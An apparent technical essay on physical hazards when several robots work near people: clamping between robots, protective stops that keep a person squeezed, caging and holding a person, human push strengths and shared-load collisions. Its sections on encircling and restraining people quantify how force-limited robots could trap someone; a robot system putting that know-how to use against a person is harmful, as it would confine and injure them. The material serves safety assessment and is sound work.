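The mistake matters most when the robot holds something with an edge. For a blunt contact with the chest, Thumm and colleagues allow 1.6 joules whether or not the person is clamped. For an edge, they allow 0.2 joules if the person is free and 0.02 joules if the person is clamped. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if a second robot clamps the person from behind, the safe speed for an edge falls to about a third.

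A designer can avoid the problem by treating every contact as a clamp. Thumm and colleagues estimated how much this would limit a robot arm by simulating one alongside recorded movements of six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks. The arm covered about 93% of its unrestricted path when the program distinguished clamps from free contacts, and 82% when it treated every contact as a clamp. For tasks like these, that seems a small loss where a second robot might be present.

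### From a brief impact to a sustained clamp

The robot from the earlier collision example has an effective mass of 5 kg and moves at 0.84 metres per second. The assessor has allowed it a brief impact of 280 N on the chest. In this case, it strikes a person whose back rests against a second, stationary robot.

Clamping barely changes the first force peak. It would be 280 N if the person were free to move and at most 297 N (0.84 × √(5 × 25,000)) if the chest could not move. The trunk is so heavy that it hardly moves during the 21 milliseconds before the peak, even with nothing behind it.

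Measurements by Kirschner and colleagues support this. They drove four robot arms into a fixed sensor that imitated a person's back, at speeds calculated for someone who could recoil. Only two of the eight readings exceeded the 420 N limit for brief contact, and the highest was 444 N. For the hand, which is much lighter and has a limit of 280 N, they expected more than 500 N and skipped the tests because that force would have overloaded the sensor.

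The second robot makes a much bigger difference after the peak. Suppose the arm locks in place at greatest compression, about 12 mm past first contact with the chest. In the collision model, a person who is free to move springs clear, and the force falls to zero about 50 milliseconds later. A person with the second robot behind them can't move away, so their chest stays compressed.

The force that remains depends on how much the back and the second robot give way. If neither does, a force of about 297 N remains on the chest. If the back tissue, with a stiffness of 35 N/mm, also compresses, the chest and back together act like a spring of 14.6 N/mm, and the remaining force is about 174 N. After half a second, the limit for the chest falls to 140 N, which both forces exceed.

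With the softer back, a little padding would be enough, because the force drops to 140 N if the second robot's surface gives way by just over 2 mm or the first robot backs off by the same distance. This supports the argument that a soft robot makes a safer support than a wall. A soft surface doesn't help if the first robot keeps pressing after the impact, with a sustained force that may not have been tested.

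### A stop that leaves the clamp closed

A robot that exceeds a limit usually stops. *17. Tabellen zu Sicherheitsfunktionen*, from the manual for a Universal Robots arm, states that exceeding any parameter limit triggers a protective stop. The arm then typically holds its position with its brakes or motors. This is sensible if the arm is carrying something heavy, but if two arms have closed on a person, they keep squeezing until somebody releases one of them.

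Two moving robots can also close further than one before they stop. Suppose each robot detects contact at 50 N and travels another 4 mm while it reacts and brakes, which is realistic at a speed of 0.1 metres per second. With the combined stiffness of 14.6 N/mm, the tissue has compressed 3.4 mm when the force reaches 50 N. One robot pressing a person against a wall then adds 4 mm of compression and stops at about 108 N, while two robots closing from opposite sides add 8 mm and stop at about 167 N.

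The robots' stopping distances add up, even though their opposing forces don't. A test of one robot against a fixed surface would therefore show a force safely below the chest limit, while the pair would exceed that limit and then hold still.

Kirschner and colleagues report that almost all collaborative robots now have a built-in response to collisions, usually backing away from the person. A robot needs space to back away, however, and a walking robot that is leaning on the person has to regain its balance first.

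### When one robot pushes harder

Suppose the front robot pushes with 140 N and the rear robot with 100 N. The net force of 40 N accelerates a 75 kg person towards the rear robot at about 0.5 m/s², which moves them roughly 7 cm in half a second if their feet don't resist.

If the rear robot regulates its force, it retreats and keeps pressing with 100 N. The person has to step back with it, but the squeeze does not grow until it runs into something. If the rear robot holds its position instead, it acts as a support, and the force on it rises to 140 N even though it does not push any harder.

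A safety function may make the weaker robot resist more force than its own limit. If the rear robot has a limit of 120 N, the front robot's push exceeds it and triggers a protective stop. The rear robot's brakes lock, and it resists as firmly as its mounting allows. The squeeze force is then 140 N.

An arm bolted to the floor can resist far more than this. A free-standing mobile robot can resist only until it slides or tips. The upright 30 kg robot in the earlier example would topple backward at 29 N, and the person may fall on top of it. If the second robot has a wall behind it, the front robot can push the person against the second robot and the second robot against the wall.

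### A clamp that looks like normal work

Robots that physically assist people have to press on them. Suppose one robot supports a frail person's back while another steadies their chest, each with an expected load of about 100 N. If the person becomes trapped between the robots, each controller still measures about 100 N and detects no fault.

A single force reading can't show whether a person is bracing with their feet, leaning on the robot for support or pressed against another machine. A person with free space behind them would normally step away from a steady push of 100 N, so a large force with no movement could count as a warning. However, somebody leaning on the robot on purpose produces the same pattern.

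A time limit has a similar drawback. A robot that backs away whenever contact lasts longer than half a second could not help anybody out of a chair. A controller with data from both robots can distinguish more of these cases, because it can detect when the two forces point towards each other.

### Detecting and releasing a clamp

*Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed experiments on releasing clamps, but they used a single flat parallel robot, in which three jointed legs move a central platform. The motors sit on the base, so the moving parts are light, but each leg folds like an elbow and can trap a hand.

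The robot had no touch-sensitive skin. Its controller estimated outside forces from the motors and joint angles, and treated anything above 10 N as contact. One neural network classified the contact as a collision or a clamp, and another identified which leg had closed. The first recognised 80% of clamps and 85% of collisions, and the second identified the correct leg more than 90% of the time. If the force rose to four times the detection threshold, the controller treated its reaction as wrong and let the robot go limp.

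The researchers used fixed obstacles to compare four reactions: going limp, retreating 50 mm along the line of the force, turning the robot's platform to open the folded leg, and retreating and turning together. In a collision, going limp ended the contact 34 milliseconds after the reaction began, compared with 74 milliseconds for retreating. But it did not end the contact in a clamp, possibly because of small magnetic forces in the motors that the controller did not compensate for.

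The other reactions all opened the clamp in less than 110 milliseconds, and simply retreating was the fastest. In further tests at up to about 0.4 metres per second, the contact force never exceeded 70 N and every contact ended within 130 milliseconds.

The success of retreating suggests that it could also free a person clamped between two separate robots. Each robot senses only one side of the clamp, so its controller might mistake the contact for an ordinary collision. This mistake need not matter, because retreating from a collision also opens a clamp. But the other robot must not keep advancing. At 0.1 metres per second, it would close a 50 mm gap in half a second.

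*SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. A robot that retreats this fast can run into itself or reach a position where its motors lose control of the platform, so the new controller prioritises avoiding both. In 72 experiments, collisions ended within 25 to 125 milliseconds and clamps within 300 milliseconds. All forces stayed below the ISO limits used for comparison.

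Clamps were harder to release at higher forces, probably because the robot had pressed further into the obstacle and had further to retreat. In one clamp, the force fell almost to zero after about 100 milliseconds and then rose again. Mohammad and colleagues caution that a person might not have had time to pull free in between.

Even the slowest release took less than half a second, the boundary for sustained contact, so the higher limit for brief contact might apply. This is debatable, because Kirschner and colleagues found conflicting definitions of quasi-static contact.

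The 2025 method also handles only one contact at a time. If several forces act on the robot at once, its controller estimates their combined effect but cannot locate each one. If the forces cancel out, it may detect nothing. Two robots with separate controllers avoid this problem because each measures its own contact.

### Two arms under one controller

A hug is a deliberate clamp, and a single controller can command both sides of it. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained the controller mentioned earlier, which lets a G1 humanoid hug people with a force threshold of 5 to 15 N. It commands both arms and adjusts the whole body to keep the robot balanced.

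The controller treats each shoulder, elbow and hand as if a spring and a damper were pulling it towards a target posture:

f = K_p (x_target − x) + K_d (v_target − v)

Here x and v are the position and velocity of that part of the arm, K_p is the stiffness of the spring, and K_d is the strength of the damper. If f exceeds a chosen threshold, the controller scales it down to the threshold. The arm then pulls no harder, however far it is from its target.

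The controller was trained in simulation, with forces pushing and pulling on the arms. In 15% of cases, forces acted on all six parts at once. Many of the target positions for these forces came from recordings of complete human postures, so that the shoulder, elbow and hand moved together plausibly.

In a simulated hug, an outside force pulled outward on the arms, as a person might when trying to get free. With the new controller, the force at the hand settled at about 10 N, compared with more than 20 N for an older type of controller trained without such forces. On the real robot, moving the wrist of a stationary arm took a peak force of 24.6 N with the older type and 51.1 N with a third controller trained to withstand strong forces. With the new controller, the force needed stayed close to the chosen threshold.

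The researchers also had the robot hug a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors, both in the correct position and deliberately misaligned. With a threshold of 10 N, the forces stayed steady in both positions. With the other two controllers, the forces rose or became unstable, or the robot could not complete the hug. The actual forces sometimes exceeded the threshold by 1 to 3 N, and Lu and colleagues suggest the robot may need touch sensors to control them more precisely.

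The threshold applies to each part of the arm separately. If all three parts of one arm push against all three parts of the other with 10 N each, the squeeze force is 30 N. At the highest threshold it is 45 N, still far below the chest limit. During training, the researchers limited the net force of simulated contacts on the robot's torso to 30 N, but this does not restrict the squeeze because opposite forces on the two arms cancel in that total.

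Two separate robots could use the same thresholds and would squeeze just as gently, but neither would have the other's position. A single controller has the positions of both hands, so it can calculate the gap between them and whether a person fits. In a separate demonstration, Lu and colleagues used a camera to estimate a person's body shape and placed the robot's hands to match.

A single controller can also open both arms together. Suppose a person between two separate robots pushes one back by 5 cm. The other is still pushing towards its own target, so it may follow the person by 5 cm and keep them clamped. To prevent this, the robots would have to exchange their positions and forces, or each would have to retreat whenever a person pushes against it.

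## Holding a person in place

Several robots can keep a person from leaving without hurting them, and sometimes without touching them. A robot parked in a doorway applies no force until somebody pushes against it, but a person behind it may be unable to reach medicine or escape a fire. Force and pressure limits are based on research on pain and injury, so they do not cover this kind of harm. In care law, however, the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales counts restricting a person's freedom of movement as restraint, even if the person does not resist.

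Robots can restrict a person's movement by blocking, surrounding or holding. Blocking closes one path, such as a door, while surrounding closes every path. Holding immobilizes part of the body, usually a limb, so the person cannot leave even through an open door.

Robots can also make a person move. An upright 75 kg person pushed at a height of 1 m starts to tip at about 74 N. Two robots that each push with 40 N together exceed this force, although each stays below the common 50 N threshold for detecting contact. The person has to step back, and robots that keep following can force them across a room.

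### Surrounding a person

In research on robotic gripping and carrying, a cage is an enclosure with no way out. *Characterizing Manipulation Robustness through Energy Margin and Caging Analysis* (2024) defines an object as caged if the configurations (combinations of position and orientation) it can reach without passing through an obstacle form a bounded region. *Caging in Time* (2024) says a group of robots cages an object when the object has no viable path out. The object can still move inside the cage, and a wall can serve as one side, as *A Convex-Combinatorial Model for Planar Caging* (2018) illustrates.

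Orientation matters because a person can turn sideways. Suppose n round robots of width w stand evenly spaced on a circle of radius R around somebody. The gap between neighbours is

2R sin(π/n) − w

When robots 50 cm wide stand on a circle of radius 60 cm around a person, three leave gaps of 54 cm, four leave 35 cm and five leave 21 cm. A person 45 cm wide and 25 cm deep can walk straight out between three robots and sideways between four, but cannot get out between five. In the corner of a room, two robots may be enough to trap someone.

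Few real enclosures are perfect, so researchers also measure how hard it is to escape. *Physics-Informed Eikonal Caging for Whole-Arm Manipulation Planning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortest time in which an object could get out at its top speed, which is infinite for a complete cage. *Robustness-Aware Tool Selection and Manipulation Planning with Learned Energy-Informed Guidance* (2025) uses the least energy needed to escape. For a 75 kg person, climbing over a robot 40 cm high takes about 290 joules. Pushing a robot back 50 cm against a resistance of 100 N takes only 50 joules, so most people would push, though a frail person may be unable to do either.

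A limit on escape time could cover some of what force limits miss. For example, an assessor could require that a slow walker can always reach the door within ten seconds, wherever the robots stand.

A cage can also move. *Collective transport via sequential caging* (2021) describes a group of robots that acts as a single gripper, enclosing an object and carrying it along. A person inside such a group would have to walk with it or be pushed.

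### Form closure and force closure

An object in form closure has no room to move. Carpin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Fingered Robotic Grasping*, define this through the gap ψ at each contact, which is zero when the surfaces touch, positive when they separate and negative when they overlap. The object is in form closure if any small movement would make at least one gap negative. The definition does not involve friction. A flat rigid object needs at least four contacts for form closure, and a three-dimensional one at least seven, according to *Grasp Stability Analysis with Passive Reactions* (2021).

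Force closure depends on pushing. A group of contacts has it if, for every outside force and torque w on the object, there are contact forces l that satisfy

Gl = −w

where the matrix G converts the contact forces into their total force and torque on the object. The contacts can only push, and the sideways part of each force cannot exceed μ times the part that presses inward.

With friction, two contacts can be enough to hold a flat object in place. *Edge-Based Recognition of Novel Objects for Robotic Grasping* (2018) gives the condition that the line between the contacts must lie within the range of directions in which each can push without slipping. For a friction coefficient of 0.5, this range extends about 27 degrees to either side of straight inward. Without friction, a flat object needs at least four contacts.

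Nguyen and Ngo (2026), in *Force-Closure Condition for Cooperative Multi-robot Pushing of Rectangular Objects*, worked out where four frictionless pushers must stand around a rectangle of length b and width a. There must be one on each side. If l₁ to l₄ are their distances along the bottom, right, top and left sides, each measured from the corner reached first when going anticlockwise, they achieve force closure exactly when

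(l₁ + l₃ − b)(l₂ + l₄ − a) < 0

Each bracket is the offset between two opposite pushers. If they face each other exactly, the offset is zero and they cannot turn the rectangle. Otherwise they turn it one way, and the condition requires the other pair to turn it the opposite way. The group can then produce any turning effect, or none, by adjusting how hard each pair pushes. The position of the rectangle's centre of mass makes no difference.

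Tugboats motivated the work, which simulated a rectangle 83 m long and 18 m wide. With offsets of −20 m and −5 m, the group could not control the rectangle's heading, and the typical error reached 536 degrees, about one and a half turns. Moving one pusher 10 m changed the second offset to +5 m and reduced the error to 2.7 degrees.

Nguyen and Ngo treated the pushers as ideal, with no force cap. Force closure also assumes that each contact can push as hard as necessary. When each robot's force is capped, a better measure is how much force the group can resist in its weakest direction. Carpin and colleagues describe such a measure for robot hands.

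Suppose four robots stand in front of a person, behind them and on either side, each capped at 100 N. If the person pushes forward, only the front robot pushes back, so without friction the group can resist at most 100 N, the same as one robot. If the robots at the sides press with 100 N each and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, friction adds up to 50 N from each, for a total of 200 N. These totals require the rear robot to stop pushing, because 100 N from behind would cancel the front robot's resistance.

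*Grasp Stability Analysis with Passive Reactions* explains that force closure makes suitable contact forces possible but does not guarantee that they will occur. Four robots in the right places may therefore fail to hold a person if each follows its own rule for how hard to push.

### Why a person is different

These contact counts apply to rigid objects. A person can duck, turn sideways or step over a low robot. Soft tissue gives way under each contact, so there is always some room to move. Seven contacts around the trunk would still leave the arms and legs free.

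A person also changes the mechanics by moving. Tang and colleagues' planner for groups of pushing robots requires values for an object's mass, its friction with the floor and the distribution of its weight over its base. A person who lifts a foot changes that weight distribution.

A person can also look for the weakest direction and push there. Zhang and colleagues come closest to modeling this, because they assume that the object actively tries to escape. But their object has limited speed and no strength, so it cannot push the robot away.

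Joints help a person slip out of an enclosure, but they also make the person easier to hold. A robot that grips a wrist works mainly against the muscles of one arm, which are much weaker than the whole body. The robot also needs less force if it grips farther from the joint, because the torque on a joint is the force times its distance from the joint. If somebody can push with 120 N at the wrist by straightening the elbow, a robot gripping halfway up the forearm needs about 240 N to stop them.

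### How hard people can push back

In *Horizontal Static Forces Exerted by Men Standing in Common Working Positions* (Kroemer and Robinson, 1971), 28 male students pushed against a panel for five seconds on floors with different grip. *Isometric Pull-Push Strengths in Workspace* (Das and Wang, 2004) measured the strength of one arm in eight men and eight women at many positions within reach. *Reference values for isometric muscle force among workers for the Netherlands* (Douma, Soer and colleagues, 2014) tested muscle force at individual joints in 462 healthy workers aged 20 to 59.

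The table compares some of their averages with the resistance of robots that each resist with 140 N, the limit for slow pressing on the chest or hand. The comparison applies if all the robots oppose the same movement and can resist that hard without slipping. The Das and Wang figures are for the position in which people were strongest.

| Action | Average force (N) | More than one robot (140 N)? | More than two (280 N)? | More than four (560 N)? | Source |
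|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-handed push, slippery floor, men | 210 | Yes | No | No | Kroemer and Robinson |
| Two-handed push, medium grip, men | 300 | Yes | Yes | No | Kroemer and Robinson |
| Two-handed push, feet against a footrest, men | 530 | Yes | Yes | No | Kroemer and Robinson |
| Push with the back, feet against a wall, men | 2,360 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kroemer and Robinson |
| One-arm pull, standing, men | 400 | Yes | Yes | No | Das and Wang |
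| One-arm pull, standing, women | 244 | Yes | No | No | Das and Wang |
| One-arm push, standing, men | 251 | Yes | No | No | Das and Wang |
| One-arm push, standing, women | 140 | Equal | No | No | Das and Wang |
| Straightening the elbow, men in their twenties | 186 | Yes | No | No | Douma and colleagues |
| Straightening the elbow, women in their fifties | 120 | No | No | No | Douma and colleagues |
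| Raising the arm sideways, women in their fifties | 114 | No | No | No | Douma and colleagues |
| Straightening the knee, women in their fifties | 244 | Yes | No | No | Douma and colleagues |

A healthy man can usually push one such robot away. Two are about an even match for him on an ordinary floor, and with his feet against a wall he can overcome four. But a single robot within its force limit can hold the arm of an average woman in her fifties against some movements.

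Some people are much weaker than average. *Normative values and predictive equations of hand-held dynamometry for upper limb muscles* (Nepomuceno, De Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) cites older Dutch measurements in which women aged 20 to 60 straightened the elbow with 68 to 141 N. People are weaker still in some directions. FAA's *Anthropometry and biomechanics* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design manual, implies that one man in 20 can push his right hand outward with no more than about 71 N when his elbow is bent at a right angle. By the manual's rule that women have 56.5% of men's upper-body strength, a weak woman could push with about 40 N, which a robot could resist with less than a third of its force limit.

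None of these studies tested children, and few of their participants were old or ill. These groups are the most likely to need physical help from robots, and robots could hold them most easily.

A helper makes a large difference, but somebody who lives alone with the robots has only their own strength. Kroemer and Robinson advise designers to double the force for two people and triple it for three, then add at most 75% of one person's force for each further person. They expect almost any healthy man to push with at least 200 N on a floor with medium grip. Two such men can push with 400 N, which is more than two robots at their force limits can resist.

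### What restraint teams can show

Douma and colleagues' method gives direct evidence that moderate force can control a limb. Physiotherapy students held a force gauge against a subject's arm or leg and pushed to make the limb give way. They succeeded in nearly every test, but could not overpower the front thigh muscles of six people. The subjects were cooperating, however, and used one muscle group at a time, whereas somebody trying to get free can twist and use the whole body.

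Teams that restrain people usually assign each member a part of the body. In a method long taught in British prisons and psychiatric hospitals, one person controls each arm and a third protects and controls the head. Others hold the legs if necessary. With both arms held, the restrained person can't use one hand to free the other or push up from the floor.

Such holds can end in death. George Floyd died in Minneapolis in 2020 after three police officers pinned him face down on the street. One knelt on his neck, another on his back, and the third held his legs. In 2010, eleven police officers restrained Olaseni Lewis, a 23-year-old patient at a London psychiatric hospital, and he died days later.

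These deaths are poor evidence about force-limited robots, because people in restraint teams have no force limit and may put much of their body weight on the person. By Kroemer and Robinson's figures, three men with firm footing can push with at least 1,500 N, while three robots capped at 140 N each can push with at most 420 N. Team members can also hear the person say they cannot breathe, though they may not let go.

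The division of the body applies to robots better than the forces do. If two robots hold a person's arms, the person can't push away a third that presses on the chest, even if each robot is within its force limit. The position of the arms can also matter, as it did for the tired men in Campbell and colleagues' sandbag experiment.

### When robots that give way still hold

A force-limited robot gives way when a person pushes harder than its cap, so defenders of per-robot limits can reasonably argue that one such robot cannot imprison a healthy adult. The argument also holds for some groups of robots. In the earlier example of four robots around a person, only the robot in front resists a push straight ahead, apart from friction against the other three.

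When several robots oppose the same movement, their force limits add up, so together they can hold a person who could push past any one of them. Two robots side by side in a corridor, each capped at 140 N, can resist 280 N if they have enough grip on the floor. That is more than the average man in Kroemer and Robinson's experiment could push on a slippery floor. A single robot can also hold a person who cannot push as hard as its cap.

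A person who can push harder than the cap may still tire. Das and Wang advise that workers should generally not use more than a third of their maximum strength for sustained tasks. For a man whose best one-arm push is 251 N, that is 84 N. He could overcome a robot that resists with 100 N at first, but it could outlast him because motors do not tire the way muscles do.

A robot can also give way without letting the person out. When somebody pushes one robot back, the others may follow and keep the person surrounded. To escape, the person has to push two robots apart faster than the group closes the gap.

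How a force-limited robot gives way affects whether a person can escape its hold. If the robot keeps its force at the cap, it retreats while the person pushes and returns when they stop. If it instead lets go and stays away, one hard push ends the hold. Letting go is safer for somebody who wants to leave, but somebody who is leaning on the robot may fall.

Letting go also works better if all the robots do it together. Suppose two robots hold a woman's wrists, and one releases her when she pulls hard. She can then turn and use her body against the other. The strongest pull Das and Wang measured in women averaged 244 N, well above 140 N. A weaker person may still be held by the second robot unless it releases when the first does.

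## Two robots carrying one load

A payload cap limits how much weight one robot holds up. It protects the robot's motors and balance, and indirectly limits the weight of an object the robot can drop on someone. It doesn't limit how high the robot lifts an object, how fast it carries it, or how much several robots can lift together. Two robots with caps of 25 kg can together lift a 50 kg wardrobe, but an assessor who looks at each robot alone has no reason to consider anything heavier than 25 kg.

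Doubling the weight of a load doubles the energy of its fall. From a height of 0.7 m, a 25 kg load releases about 172 joules and a 50 kg load about 343 joules. If the robots instead set the 50 kg wardrobe down on somebody's hand, it can press with up to 490 N, 3.5 times the limit for slow pressing. One robot's 25 kg load would also exceed that limit, at 245 N, so a payload cap is a poor substitute for a force limit even when a robot works alone.

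### Unequal shares of the weight

Some controllers for joint carrying assign each robot a share of the load. *Communication-based Decentralized Cooperative Object Transportation Using Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2018) does this with coefficients between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. But if two robots lift a load by its ends, the position of its centre of mass determines how much weight each one carries. Suppose two robots with a limit of 25 kg each lift a 40 kg wardrobe whose centre of mass is 30% of the way along it. The robot nearer the centre of mass carries 28 kg and the other 12 kg, so the nearer one is over its limit even though their combined limit is 50 kg.

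With four robots, small differences in height also affect how the load is shared. A rigid table on an uneven floor may rest mainly on two diagonally opposite legs, and the same can happen when four robots hold it by the corners. If the table weighs 80 kg, two of the robots may carry close to 40 kg each.

Weight shifting between the robots also makes it harder to detect contact with a person. The torque expected in a robot's joints depends on its share of the load. If 5 kg shifts from one robot to the other, the force on each changes by 49 N, just under the default detection threshold of 50 N. Engineers then have to accept false alarms, raise the threshold or measure each robot's share continuously.

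### Being hit by a shared load

The collision model used for single robots also applies to robots that rigidly grip a shared load. If two robots, each with an effective mass of 5 kg, carry a 10 kg panel forward at speed v, all three move together. Their momentum is (5 + 5 + 10)v and their kinetic energy is ½(5 + 5 + 10)v², so the model treats them as one 20 kg robot. In a collision with a 40 kg chest, the reduced mass is 20 × 40 / 60, or 13.3 kg.

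One of these robots may move at 0.84 metres per second with empty hands. If the pair carries the panel at that speed, the peak force on the chest is 0.84 × √(13.3 × 25,000), or about 485 N. The limit is 280 N, so the safe speed falls to 0.48 metres per second. The table gives results for other loads. Its last column is based on the 140 N limit for slow pressing, on the assumption that the chest cannot recoil.

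| Robots and load | Combined effective mass (kg) | Peak force at 0.84 m/s, chest free (N) | Safe speed, chest free (m/s) | Safe speed, chest clamped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, empty hands | 5 | 280 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| One robot, 10 kg panel | 15 | 439 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Two robots, 10 kg panel | 20 | 485 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| One robot, 25 kg load | 30 | 550 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Two robots, 50 kg load | 60 | 651 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

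The panel accounts for about six-sevenths of the drop in safe speed from 0.84 to 0.48 metres per second, and the second robot accounts for the rest. The second robot's share would be larger with heavier robots, at about two-fifths if each had an effective mass of 15 kg.

An assessor who divides the panel's weight between the robots will set the speed too high. If each robot counts as 5 kg plus half the panel, its calculated safe speed is 0.63 metres per second, and the pair would hit the chest with about 360 N. Counting the whole panel for each robot gives 0.54 metres per second and a force of about 310 N, only 11% above the limit. Per-robot limits are therefore nearly adequate here, provided the assessment of each robot includes the full weight of the shared load. But an assessor can't tell from a robot's 25 kg payload cap that the full load may weigh 50 kg.

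The 20 kg figure applies when the person is in line with the centre of the load. If the panel is moving broadside and only one end hits the person, the panel pivots and the effective mass at that end is about 8 kg, which gives a peak force of about 343 N at 0.84 metres per second. The robots' contribution to the effective mass also varies with each arm's posture and the direction of impact. According to Zanella and colleagues, the standard's rule of thumb often overstates an arm's effective mass but understates it in some postures.

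As the load gets heavier, the safe speed for a chest that is free to recoil levels off and never falls below 0.28 metres per second, because the chest's own 40 kg limits how much energy goes into compressing it. In the example with the 50 kg load, the robots and load have 3.9 joules of kinetic energy at the safe speed, and the chest tissue stores at most 1.6 joules. The rest keeps the load and the person moving, so the person may still fall.

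### Softer grips

A soft grip lowers the force because the robots' mass acts on the person later than the panel's does. If the grips are very soft, only the 10 kg panel contributes to the first peak, which is about 376 N at 0.84 metres per second. With real grips, the first peak lies between 376 and 485 N. The panel itself is heavy and hard, so soft grips can raise the safe speed to at most 0.63 metres per second.

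The larger benefit of a grip that can give way is that the robot has more time to brake. If the grip can move 5 cm, a robot moving at 0.84 metres per second has at least 60 milliseconds to brake before the grip reaches its limit. With rigid grips, the force on the chest peaks after about 36 milliseconds.

Kumbhar, Kulkarni and Artemiadis tested this kind of softness on hardware in *Efficient and Compliant Control Framework for Versatile Human-Humanoid Collaborative Transportation* (2025). A person and Agility's humanoid robot Digit carried a 15 kg box together. The controller made the robot behave as if it were connected to the box by springs and dampers. The pair worked most efficiently when the robot's hands were compliant but its footsteps responded less readily. The researchers say compliance also acts as a cushion that helps the robot keep its balance, so a soft grip need not make carrying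 less stable.

Soft covers can also reduce collision forces, and *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) examines them for a single robot. They don't protect a person if the bare edge of a panel hits first.

### Squeezing the load

Robots that hold one object also push and pull against each other through it. *Cooperative Manipulation via Internal Force Regulation* (2019) calls these the internal forces, h_int. They satisfy

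G h_int = 0

where G is the matrix from the force-closure condition. They don't accelerate the object, but they strain it and may damage it, as *Planning and Control of Uncertain Cooperative Mobile Manipulator-Endowed Systems under Temporal-Logic Tasks* (2023) points out.

Small errors in position can produce large internal forces. Suppose two robots hold the ends of a rigid panel with arms that each have a stiffness of 10 N/mm. If one robot steps 20 mm too close to the other, they compress the panel with 100 N. The panel doesn't move, so a camera would show nothing wrong. If the panel buckles or breaks, the robots lurch towards each other and towards anyone between them.

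Squeezing is necessary when robots without grippers lift a box by pressing flat pads against opposite sides, because friction holds the box up. If the coefficient of friction is μ, each side needs a force of at least mg/(2μ). For a 15 kg box and μ = 0.5, that is 147 N, slightly more than the 140 N limit for slow pressing on a hand, so two robots capped at 140 N could not lift it. Designers could use pads with more friction (μ = 1 would halve the force) or add robots to share the force. They could also raise the cap during carrying, but then a hand caught between a pad and the box would bear the full 147 N.

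Pandit, Shrestha and Fern (2025), in *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport*, trained four-legged robots with arms to lift boxes this way without exchanging messages. In simulated teams of three, two robots on one side of the box together pressed about as hard as the one on the other side. The robots had trained only in pairs, and nobody had programmed them to balance their forces.

Even large teams struggled to press hard enough once the box weighed around 15 kg. When the robots could track the box continuously, they dropped it in 18% of trials and fell or collided in 5%. When they knew its position only at the start, these figures rose to 60% and 40%. For safety, the researchers used boxes of only 1 to 2 kg when they tested teams of two, three and four real robots.

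### Humanoids that lift together

The most detailed results on humanoids come from Pandit, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control*. They used a model of Digit with rubber-covered pads instead of hands. A planner specifies where each robot should hold the object and how the object should move. Each robot then runs its own copy of the controller 50 times a second, without communicating with the others.

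The researchers first trained one simulated robot to approach, hold, lift and carry a box, then trained pairs to carry a box together. The boxes weighed 0.5 to 1.5 kg. They then tested teams of one to ten robots in 1,000 simulated trials per team size, with the load rising from 1 kg for one robot to 10 kg for ten. Every team size lifted the load in more than 97% of trials. Teams of three dropped it most often, in 5.5% of trials. Additional robots held the load more steadily, reducing its typical tilt from 8 degrees with one robot to 1.2 degrees with ten.

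They also tried loads of 10 to 50 kg. One robot could handle only the lightest load, while larger teams could carry heavier ones. The table gives the results for five objects the controller was not trained on.

| Object | Load (kg) | Robots | Lifted (% of trials) | Dropped or lost contact (%) | Greatest tilt (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cabinet | 20 | 2 | 97.2 | 2.0 | 21 |
| Fridge | 20 | 2 | 95.4 | 4.6 | 4 |
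| Wooden log | 20 | 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Bed | 40 | 4 | 85.2 | 0.4 | 7 |
| Concrete slab | 30 | 2 | 100 | 0.0 | 13 |

Training with a partner mattered most for the bed. A controller trained without a partner lifted the bed in 44% of trials. When the same controller was used with the cabinet, the tilt reached 64 degrees.

Each trial lasted only eight seconds, and a 2% drop rate would be high for a machine that carries furniture past people every day. The robots also didn't match their commanded speeds closely. With the cabinet, the typical error was 0.34 metres per second, more than half of the highest commanded speed of 0.6. Some of that error may come from moving too slowly, but the load could still exceed a speed limit set in the planner. At 0.6 metres per second, the 30 kg slab would hit a chest with about 393 N, before counting the robots' mass.

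Pandit and colleagues showed two physical Digit robots lifting, carrying and handing over a cardboard box, with a motion-capture system supplying the box's position. They gave no success rate. The heavy loads and the large teams have been tested only in simulation.

Robots that rely on their own cameras do much worse. *CoHuB* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested eight learned controllers on ten household-style tasks with simulated G1 humanoids, running 100 trials of each task per controller. The best controller delivered a laundry basket in 61% of trials and a table in 39%. It lifted them in 99% and 100% of trials, so nearly all its failures happened while the robots were carrying or placing the load. Three robots moved a large round table in 80% of trials, but when two had to carry a table through a door that a third held open, the best result was 20%.

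Other teams are removing some of these restrictions. *Heave-Ho* (Wang, 2026) describes humanoids that coordinate by speech, without a network connection, with one leading and the others following. Wang trained the system on two identical robots, extended it to teams of up to ten, including robots of different types, and also tested it on real humanoids. In a company video, two humanoids from Figure made a bed together, according to Laughing Squid's *Two Autonomous Humanoid Robots Seamlessly Work Together to Make the Bed*. They exchanged no messages, and each inferred the other's intentions from its movements. The video shows that household robots can already share a load without a common controller, although a duvet is far less dangerous than a wardrobe.

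### When one robot stops or lets go

When robots carry a box together, it may tilt or slip if one lifts while another is still taking hold, as *EgoSwarm* (2026) explains. In trials by Park and colleagues, the basket fell and the round table tilted when a robot lost its grip during transport.

When a robot loses its grip on one end of a long panel, that end can hit the floor faster than an object dropped from the same height. Suppose two robots hold a uniform 2 m panel 1 m above the floor, and one loses its grip while the other keeps its end in place. If the panel pivots freely, the loose end lands at √(3gh), or 5.4 metres per second, compared with 4.4 metres per second for a dropped object. The remaining robot then has to support a load that may be twice its payload cap, and it may drop its own end or fall over.

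A protective stop creates a different problem if only one robot makes it. Suppose two 30 kg robots are carrying a panel in single file, facing each other. If the front one stops and the rear one keeps walking, the panel pushes the front one backward. An upright robot of this size topples backward at about 29 N, so capping the rear robot's force at 140 N would not prevent it from knocking the front one onto somebody. If they walk side by side instead, the panel swings around the stopped robot and sweeps through space outside both robots' planned paths.

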